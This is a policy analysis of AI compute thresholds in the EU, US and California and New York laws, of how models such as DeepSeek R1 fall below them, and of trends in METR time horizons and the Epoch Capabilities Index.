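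If we measure a model's power by its training compute, the effective threshold is

T = max(10^26, C_open)

where C_open is the compute of the largest open-weight model. In January 2025 the largest one known was Meta's Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25, so the exemption had no effect and T was 10^26. If someone had then published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, T would have quadrupled that day. Commerce would not have needed to forecast the market, as it did for computers.

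Measuring a model's power by capability instead of training compute could give a very different result. DeepSeek published R1's weights in the same month as the rule, and under a capability measure, their release could have exempted closed models trained with far more compute. Officials would have needed a way to rank models by capability, and would have had to defend the ranking to companies with money at stake.

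The exemption would also have let any company, quite possibly a Chinese one, free its rivals' closed models from an American export limit by publishing a sufficiently powerful model. That may be acceptable in an export control, because the rule can't take back a model that everyone already has.

Exempting a capability because a free model already has it makes less sense in a safety law, since the capability is still dangerous. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use the exclusion merely because an open model provides the same information.

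### Thresholds in dollars

SB 1047's cost test would have worked like a compute threshold that rises over time. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. At that price, any model above the compute threshold also meets the $100 million cost test.

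If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost of 10^26 operations falls below $100 million in about ten months. After that, SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have determined which models the bill covered. The compute that $100 million buys grows tenfold in 5.8 years, while the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 1.4 years if they keep growing 5× a year. The cost test would therefore have slowed the growth in the number of regulated models but not stopped it. The bill would also have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation.

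SB 53's definition of a large developer has no inflation adjustment. With 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the revenue threshold would slowly cover smaller companies. Companies' own growth has a much larger effect than inflation. A developer with $50 million in revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in about two years.

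Cheaper chips will also weaken the compute half of the state laws' test for large developers. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations would cost about $19 million after five years, which many large banks and retailers could afford. A company's duties would then depend mostly on its revenue. A large bank that trained a frontier model would take on the full set of duties, while a start-up with an identical model would have only the lighter ones.

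### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed that regulators focus on large AI developers instead of individual models. Ball had already criticised compute thresholds in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares them with American banking law, which has stricter rules for larger banks. Banks still generally want to grow, whereas AI developers already have a reason to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another.

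Ball also sees no good way to update the threshold. Raising it as the largest training runs grow would cover only a few companies that already test their models, while leaving it fixed would eventually cover much of the industry. He would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models, though he accepts that reporting requirements at the largest scale could still be useful.

Regulating the company rather than individual models has practical advantages. Protecting weights, responding to incidents and controlling the internal use of unreleased models depend more on the organisation than on any one model. A company may also update a model many times without a clear point at which it becomes a new one. The state laws already take this approach in part, by placing their risk-framework duties on large developers.

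New York's original law went further. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

But spending and revenue are proxies too, and they also drift. A running total of spending like New York's can only rise, so a developer that keeps training frontier models will eventually pass the limit, however far behind the leaders it falls. A yearly spending limit avoids that, but as chips get cheaper, a company just below the limit can buy more compute each year. Spending is also a cost, so Ball's objection to compute applies to it too. Transformer argues that the money spent on a model and its number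 of users are less closely related to performance than compute is.

Revenue passes Ball's test because companies want more of it, but it depends on customers rather than research. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train the most capable model in the world and have no revenue. In all three states, it would have to report serious safety incidents and, once it released the model to others, provide a transparency report, but it wouldn't need a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

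## Capable models trained below the thresholds

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, although DeepSeek had trained it with less than half the compute of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The AI Act accounts for occasional exceptions by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. But this works only while strong models below the threshold are few enough for officials to find them. Whether they stay rare depends on how developers got so much capability from so little compute.

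### How much compute the models used

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* first estimates the compute used to train R1's base model, V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million hours of chip time, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed. Epoch AI finds this plausible for such a model and sees no evidence that DeepSeek understated its costs, but the check relies on DeepSeek's own published figures.

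R1 needed further training on top of V3, and Epoch AI estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate could be twice the true figure, because DeepSeek hadn't disclosed its batch size, and a second round may have used about as much again. Counting both rounds in full brings R1 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. OODA Loop's *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train* reports a lower cost that DeepSeek gave later. That cost excludes V3's pre-training. An unofficial summary, *DeepSeek R1*, puts the chip time behind the $294,000 at about 147,000 hours, less than 6% of what V3 took. On any of these figures, R1 is well below 10^25 FLOP.

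OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, raises a problem for the American threshold instead. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

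Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5's training compute, and outside estimates for GPT-4.5 vary. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A comment in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used a tenth as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5, these estimates would put GPT-5 between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but below the American one.

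Other leading models were probably in the same range. Epoch AI finds that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. If GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26, OpenAI would still have company-level duties under California's law, but it wouldn't owe a transparency report on a later model trained below that threshold.

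ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3's smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. That figure probably belongs to the largest version instead, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through a filtered online service. One pass through the 771 billion training tokens would take the smallest version only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach the reported figure. The largest version would have needed between two and three.

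Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call these judgements subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk. A lower compute threshold wouldn't bring ESM3 under the EU's systemic-risk rules, because the Commission, in its guidelines, expects a general-purpose model to generate language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to revise the guidelines and designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model.

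The 2023 US executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have covered the largest ESM3 model but probably not the publicly downloadable version. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools. These tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers, and the tools' abilities depend more on data quality.

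### Better algorithms and data

Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but scores significantly lower. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, and suspects that DeepSeek also had better data. V3's mixture-of-experts design saves a lot of compute. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same data, six times the EU's threshold. Such a model would also have been more capable than V3, so the saving at equal capability is smaller. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* agrees that V3 is extremely good for its compute.

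Estimates of how fast such gains accumulate differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 3× a year. A December 2025 estimate of the rate is about 6×, with a range of 1× to 50×. Estimates of catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls, range from 16× to 60×. The table applies each rate to a model that initially took 10^25 FLOP.

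| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over two years | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 9× | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2025, central | 6× | 36× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| December 2025, low end | 1× | 1× | 10^25 |
| December 2025, high end | 50× | 2,500× | 4 × 10^21 |
| Catch-up, low end | 16× | 256× | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Catch-up, high end | 60× | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

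The comparison between Llama and V3 fits the lower rates but can't rule out the higher ones. V3 came out about eight months after Meta's first Llama 3 70B and used about half the compute, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year. V3 is also the better model, so the true gain was larger. But Meta released its last 70B Llama in the same month as V3, so part of the gap comes from differences between the companies rather than progress over time.

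For a regulator who wants to catch a fixed level of capability, catch-up progress is the relevant kind, because developers can reproduce a dangerous ability by the cheapest method available. At 60× a year, matching a 10^25-FLOP model after two years would take less than $4,000 of chip time, assuming a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second runs at 40% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour. No compute threshold set that low would be useful. At 3× a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10^24 FLOP, which would be burdensome but possible.

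### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs are a much richer signal than raw text, so the student needs less training. In an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models.

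The total compute behind a student model includes its own training, the teacher's training and the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs. Epoch AI notes that current rules typically count only the student's own training. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which covers some distillation, but recital 111 doesn't mention the teacher's training. A developer could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private and sell a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

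Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distilling a larger "teacher" model into a smaller "student" saves up to 10× in compute. They propose either regulating every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for students, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The 10× figure is based mainly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, but students often perform worse than their teachers. In their plot of performance against compute, the best distilled models need 60% less compute than ordinary models to reach the same performance, a saving of only 2.5×.

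Transferring reasoning skills from one model to another seems to take especially little compute. Before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an earlier version of R1. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the examples' length, this took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI suggests that this ease of transfer may be why companies such as OpenAI want to keep their models' reasoning secret.

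Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters, which takes less compute than training a large model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%. The AI Act probably counts the compute used both before and after the enlargement, but the total can still fall below the threshold when a model trained from scratch would have exceeded it.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

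DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of R1, by having V3 write many answers to each question. Most of the questions had answers that a program could check, for example by running tests on code. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make better-than-average answers more likely, and repeated this for about 8,000 steps. Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%.

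OpenAI's o1 shows a similar jump. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. Some of the improvement comes from letting o1 think for longer before it answers, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards a threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this from a scaling law for pre-training, under which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's error by 2%, about the smallest change that researchers can reliably detect. But by DeepSeek's figures, training R1-Zero took about 4% as much chip time as training V3. The rule would therefore not have counted the stage that made V3 competitive with o1.

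Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. This helps to explain why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster than it could work out how to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, and competitors were pressing it to release something. Larger pre-training runs still worked, but developers had found ways to improve models with less compute. tmychow finds that GPT-4.5 performs about as well as its size predicts.

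Reinforcement learning should become a smaller source of error as it grows. Epoch AI estimates that developers have increased its compute tenfold every three to five months. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it would match pre-training within a year, even if pre-training grows 5× a year. After that, it can grow no faster than the total compute budget. The EU and the American state laws count reinforcement learning toward training compute. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for GPT-6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing that forecast would require a figure for the model's training compute.

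### More compute at the time of use

A user can also get better results from a finished model by spending more compute on each question. One simple method, best-of-n sampling, generates many answers and keeps the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute this replaces:

| Task | Extra compute at the time of use | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| General | 100× to 1,000× | about 100× |
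| Mathematics and coding | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

For general tasks, more inference compute than this usually brings little further gain. Pistillo and Villalobos would add the equivalent training compute to a model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. With 1,000 times as much, it would count as a 10^26 model and exceed the EU's threshold. (They print the larger figure as 10^15, which is 10,000 times as much.)

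These rates are good enough to show that the effect is large, but not to decide which models a law covers. They come mostly from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis and from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Best-of-n sampling also needs a way to recognise the best answer, such as running tests on a thousand attempts at a program, and nobody can check a thousand business plans that way. Reasoning models use extra compute to work through a problem at length, so the older rates may not apply to them. Pistillo and Villalobos call their example purely illustrative.

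They also doubt that developers would find it economical to avoid a threshold this way. At 10^11 FLOP per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. Using 1,000 times as much compute per answer raises that to 10^17 FLOP, which would take an A100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed about 13 minutes. A company answering a million questions a day this way would need more than 9,000 chips running around the clock. But a person with one important question, who may be planning an attack, can easily wait 13 minutes.

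Users, rather than developers, often decide how much compute to use when running a model. The same model could therefore be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and a developer can't know in advance what every customer will do. Tools such as a web browser or a place to run code also make a model more capable without extra training.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Compute thresholds also ignore how people use a model after training. R1 and ESM3 are both evidence for her argument.

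Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute is linked to a model's training error, training error to capabilities, and capabilities to risk, but each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They therefore use compute only as a first filter. In their view, regulators should attach duties that are easy to meet to compute and save more demanding ones for better measures, such as tests of dangerous capabilities.

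One claimed advantage of this filter is that developers can estimate compute before training, but that advantage has weakened. A company plans a large pre-training run months ahead, but DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, and Epoch AI estimates that a round of reinforcement learning could have taken about a week. A regulator who learns about a base model in advance may still have little warning before further training makes it more capable.

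Another advantage they claim is outside checking. This is possible in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to do it. Cloud companies already keep billing records that would help. Software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide what they are doing. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

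Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to change gradually. They thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler last revised their paper. If reasoning training is worth a 10× increase in compute, that is only one order of magnitude, which weakens their prediction but doesn't clearly refute it. They had also suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such improvements, which would have been enough to cover a gain of this size.

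### When the filter would miss the models that matter

Suppose a model trained with C FLOP performs as well as a standard model trained with m × C. The multiplier m includes better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. If every developer adopts the same improvement, every m rises equally and the ranking by compute doesn't change. As a way to find the most advanced models, the filter fails only when multipliers differ enough between developers. If the leading model used F FLOP and the threshold is T, a model just below the threshold catches up when

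m / m_F = F / T

where m_F is the leading model's multiplier. Take the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 for F. With a threshold of 10^25, the smaller model needs a multiplier 50 times the leader's, but with a threshold of 10^26 it needs one only five times as high. A single advance like reasoning training, at roughly 10×, would then be enough if the leader didn't have it. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would therefore reduce the number of models to review but make the filter much easier to defeat.

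So far, this kind of advantage hasn't lasted long. Competitors adopted reasoning training within months, partly because DeepSeek published its methods. A laboratory that kept a 50-fold improvement secret could train a leading model below both thresholds. Combining several smaller improvements might have the same effect, although nobody knows how far the gains multiply.

The filter would also fail if extra training compute stopped giving large developers an advantage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators rely on having a few well-known companies to watch. If data runs short or returns to scale decline, many more companies could reach the same level, and a threshold would no longer identify the ones that matter. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when reports suggested that gains from pre-training were stalling, and GPT-4.5's results make that look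 less likely. But his conclusion would still hold if methods that need less compute kept improving small models faster than companies can enlarge their training runs.

The ranking of general-purpose models hardly matters for specialised dangers, since a protein model can be risky while far from the frontier in general ability. The filter also can't find every model that reaches a fixed level of danger, because rising efficiency keeps reducing the compute needed to reach it. It can alert a regulator to the first models with a new general ability, as long as those still come from large training runs. The known cases mostly support this for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI places o1 above that level, and GPT-5 was probably above it too.

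### Governing inference

Since every compute threshold in force depends on training, Ansari proposes regulating use as well. He rates twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting how people run models. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. He adds that this doesn't make them ready for enforcement, and none is adequate against a state that runs its own models. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five.

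Cloud companies would find use harder to monitor than training, although they supply the chips for both and so would be the natural place to start. A training run is one large job for one identifiable customer, while use consists of enormous numbers of small requests, often sent by software. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run does.

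Ansari argues that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute when it runs. Pistillo and Villalobos propose the same 100-fold exchange, so his figure adds no independent support for their rates. His broader argument doesn't depend on the exact number, and he still regards training thresholds as a useful first screen.

Cloud companies' controls don't apply to models that people run on their own hardware, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. If so, a regulator who relied on cloud companies would have less than a year before people could use the same capabilities at home.

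## Trends in measured capability: has the pace changed, and when is a level crossed?

A regulator who no longer trusts compute as a guide to capability can try to track capability directly. Two public data series are meant to do this, one by measuring the length of software tasks that a model can complete and the other by combining many benchmark scores into a single number. Both have risen steeply, and analysts have used both to argue that progress sped up in 2024. But the evidence for that claim is thinner than it looks on the graphs, because the trend lines are based on only 17 record-setting models in one series and 11 in the other.

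### How a time horizon is built

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the running record of a California nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled programmers to complete a set of tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. It then gives a model several attempts at every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

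p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Setting p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes β roughly 0.6. On that curve, the model would still complete a 40-hour task about a third of the time. Its success rate falls gradually, with no sharp change at 12 hours, and a regulator who chose 80% instead of 50% would get a horizon a tenth as long. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. One of the original study's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

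Capability measurements are weakest for long tasks. The current task set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that no task is longer than 30 hours and that a fifth of the estimated lengths are probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

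In the same analysis, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Legal duties triggered by the 50% horizon could therefore stop applying to a model because it had become more reliable on easy tasks.

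### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. With a slope a for how sharply the benchmark separates models, the expected score is

score = 1 / {1 + exp[−a × (C − D)]}

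Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so two models can be compared even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. This lets the index continue after individual benchmarks saturate.

The index's scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. A point on this scale is not a natural unit, as an hour is, so a claim that the index is rising twice as fast as before depends partly on the logistic formula used to calculate it. A different formula could rank the models in the same order but stretch or compress the upper end of the scale.

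### One series, three doubling times

METR's January 2026 table gives the time that the 50% horizon took to double over three periods:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the three figures would be about equal. That they fall so steadily is some evidence of a speed-up, but less than it looks, because the newest models are in all three rows and the last row has the fewest models to average out their errors. (The first row also borrows estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from an older set of tasks.)

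Changing the tasks also changed the measured trend. Under the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A regulator who read 165 days in 2025 and 131 days in January 2026 would therefore have seen an acceleration that came largely from the change in tasks.

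The estimated doubling time changed again as METR added models and made corrections. akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 123 days in February 2026, after METR added Opus 4.6. In March METR corrected a penalty term that had made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as accessed in October, reports 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Choosing a very short window changes the estimate much more. akimakimov's own fit to the last six months of data gave 45.5 days, which would multiply the horizon by 260 in a year.

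### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Instead of comparing windows, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for the date at which the slope changed. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date τ:

C = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so c = 0 means there was no break. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of the break date τ and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

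A line with a break always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The line with a break had the lower, and therefore better, score on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. Epoch AI converts these into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break. But there are only 17 data points, and the usual small-sample correction cuts the AIC odds to about 2 to 1.

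Epoch AI also chose the date after seeing the data, which makes false breaks more likely, as it does with the Chow test. AIC and BIC don't correct for this because they treat τ as an ordinary parameter, so the odds in favour of a break are probably somewhat too high even before accounting for the sample size.

Epoch AI resampled the models and got 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. A speed-up looks likely, but the figure of 1.85 is too uncertain to base a forecast on. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and some of their scores are very uncertain. The score for Megatron-Turing NLG, from January 2022, could be anywhere from 94 to 127. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, although that would leave very few records from before April 2024.

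Epoch AI connects the speed-up with reasoning models, the most popular explanation, but OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the speed-up's date. METR's series doesn't settle whether this explanation is right. Epoch AI put a break in the older METR data in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, cites a fit that puts the break in February or March and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend.

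Part of the mismatch may come from forcing the two fitted lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores followed by faster growth, the line through the later scores, extended backwards, would meet the earlier line before the date of the jump. With Epoch AI's two slopes, a three-point jump in September would put the fitted break in April, five months too early. Epoch AI describes the single break as a simple case and says that real accelerations may be more continuous.

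### What a list of record-holders can show

Both trends use only record-holders, and a list of records can only go up. If 149 models varied randomly in quality, with no progress over time, an average of about 5.6 would still beat every earlier model (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/149). Any list of five records gets the highest possible Mann-Kendall score for its length, with Z = 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. A significant result on five or more records is therefore not evidence of progress, because the test would give one even if models were not improving.

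The number of records is more informative. If there were no progress, the number among 149 independent models would have a standard deviation of about 2, so 17 records is nearly six standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The models aren't independent, since companies release several versions of each, but only strong dependence could explain a gap that large.

Nobody seriously doubts that models improved, though. Whether they improved faster is a question about slopes, and there are a few ways to test it:

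- Fit all models instead of only the records. This uses far more data, but the result also reflects how many small, cheap models companies chose to release.
- Divide each gain between records by the time it took, and test whether these yearly rates rise.
- Compare a single slope with a changing one, as Epoch AI did.

Record scores can mislead even about the rate of progress, because the top-scoring model is more likely than others to have a score inflated by measurement error. If every model were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten would score about 3 points too high and the best of 40 about 4.3. More releases per year would then look like faster progress.

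Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with several of these problems. It repeats the analysis on records, on the main numbered releases of three companies, and on two daily versions of the series in which busy months don't count for more. It also judges each curve by how well it predicts later data instead of how well it fits past data. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity, to the data up to a given date and measured their errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the test.

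Progress accelerated on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On these, a separate line for reasoning models fit best, with a jump at the start and a slope two to three times as steep. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which was built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in trend.

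This is better evidence than the search for a break date, but it is still imperfect because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it fitted a separate trend line to them. The three measures also overlap, since all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

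The cleanest way to avoid the date problem is to name the date first and then wait for new data. Something close to this happened with METR's series. METR's original report, in March 2025, noted that doubling times might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, though *METR Time Horizons* points out that this rested on only six data points. In the January 2026 table, the doubling time since 2024 is about three months, an estimate based partly on several models that didn't exist at the time of the original report.

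### Signs of another change since October 2025

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's break, so this would be a second acceleration.

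Much of the difference comes from the newest models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had calculated a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models the company hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi thinks the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, with no change in slope afterwards. That explanation is hard to support once the internal models are included. A regulator who follows only public releases would therefore be late in deciding how to model the trend, and might decide wrongly.

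METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Outsiders can't weigh these concerns themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that removing it makes the work harder to check, but says publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

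Epoch AI's public index has changed too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a move to a Bayesian model on 4 November, meant to give better-justified uncertainty. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. If the record had grown by 15.5 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's 154, it would have reached about 170 by November. Globaia, using Epoch AI's data from after September, gives 174. But the same data put GPT-4 at 122 instead of 125.8, so the scale has shifted, and the extra four points can't count as a further speed-up. A law that used an ECI score as its threshold would have to specify the edition of the index.

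### Forecasting the day a model reaches 40 hours

Suppose a regulator in November 2025 wanted to know when a model would reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week. The leading model in METR's January table was Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. The crossing-time formula for training compute works here too. Written with a doubling time D, a current horizon H0 and a level T, it becomes

t = D × log2(T/H0)

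Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, and log2(2,400/320) is 2.91 doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 258 days | August 2026 |
| 131 days | 380 days | December 2026 |
| 196 days | 571 days | June 2027 |

The choice of window alone changes the date by ten months. The starting point is just as uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the threshold would be crossed in 500 days starting from the low end and 225 days starting from the high end. Starting from a trend line fitted to many models would reduce this error, but forecasters would again have to choose which models to include.

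METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% lower starting point adds about a third of a doubling, which delays the forecast crossing by 28, 42 or 63 days, depending on the assumed doubling time.

Three later measurements give a partial check. The forecasts below all start from 320 minutes in late November 2025.

| Model | Forecast at 89 / 131 / 196 days | METR's measurement (95% interval) |
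|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9.4 / 7.9 / 6.9 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
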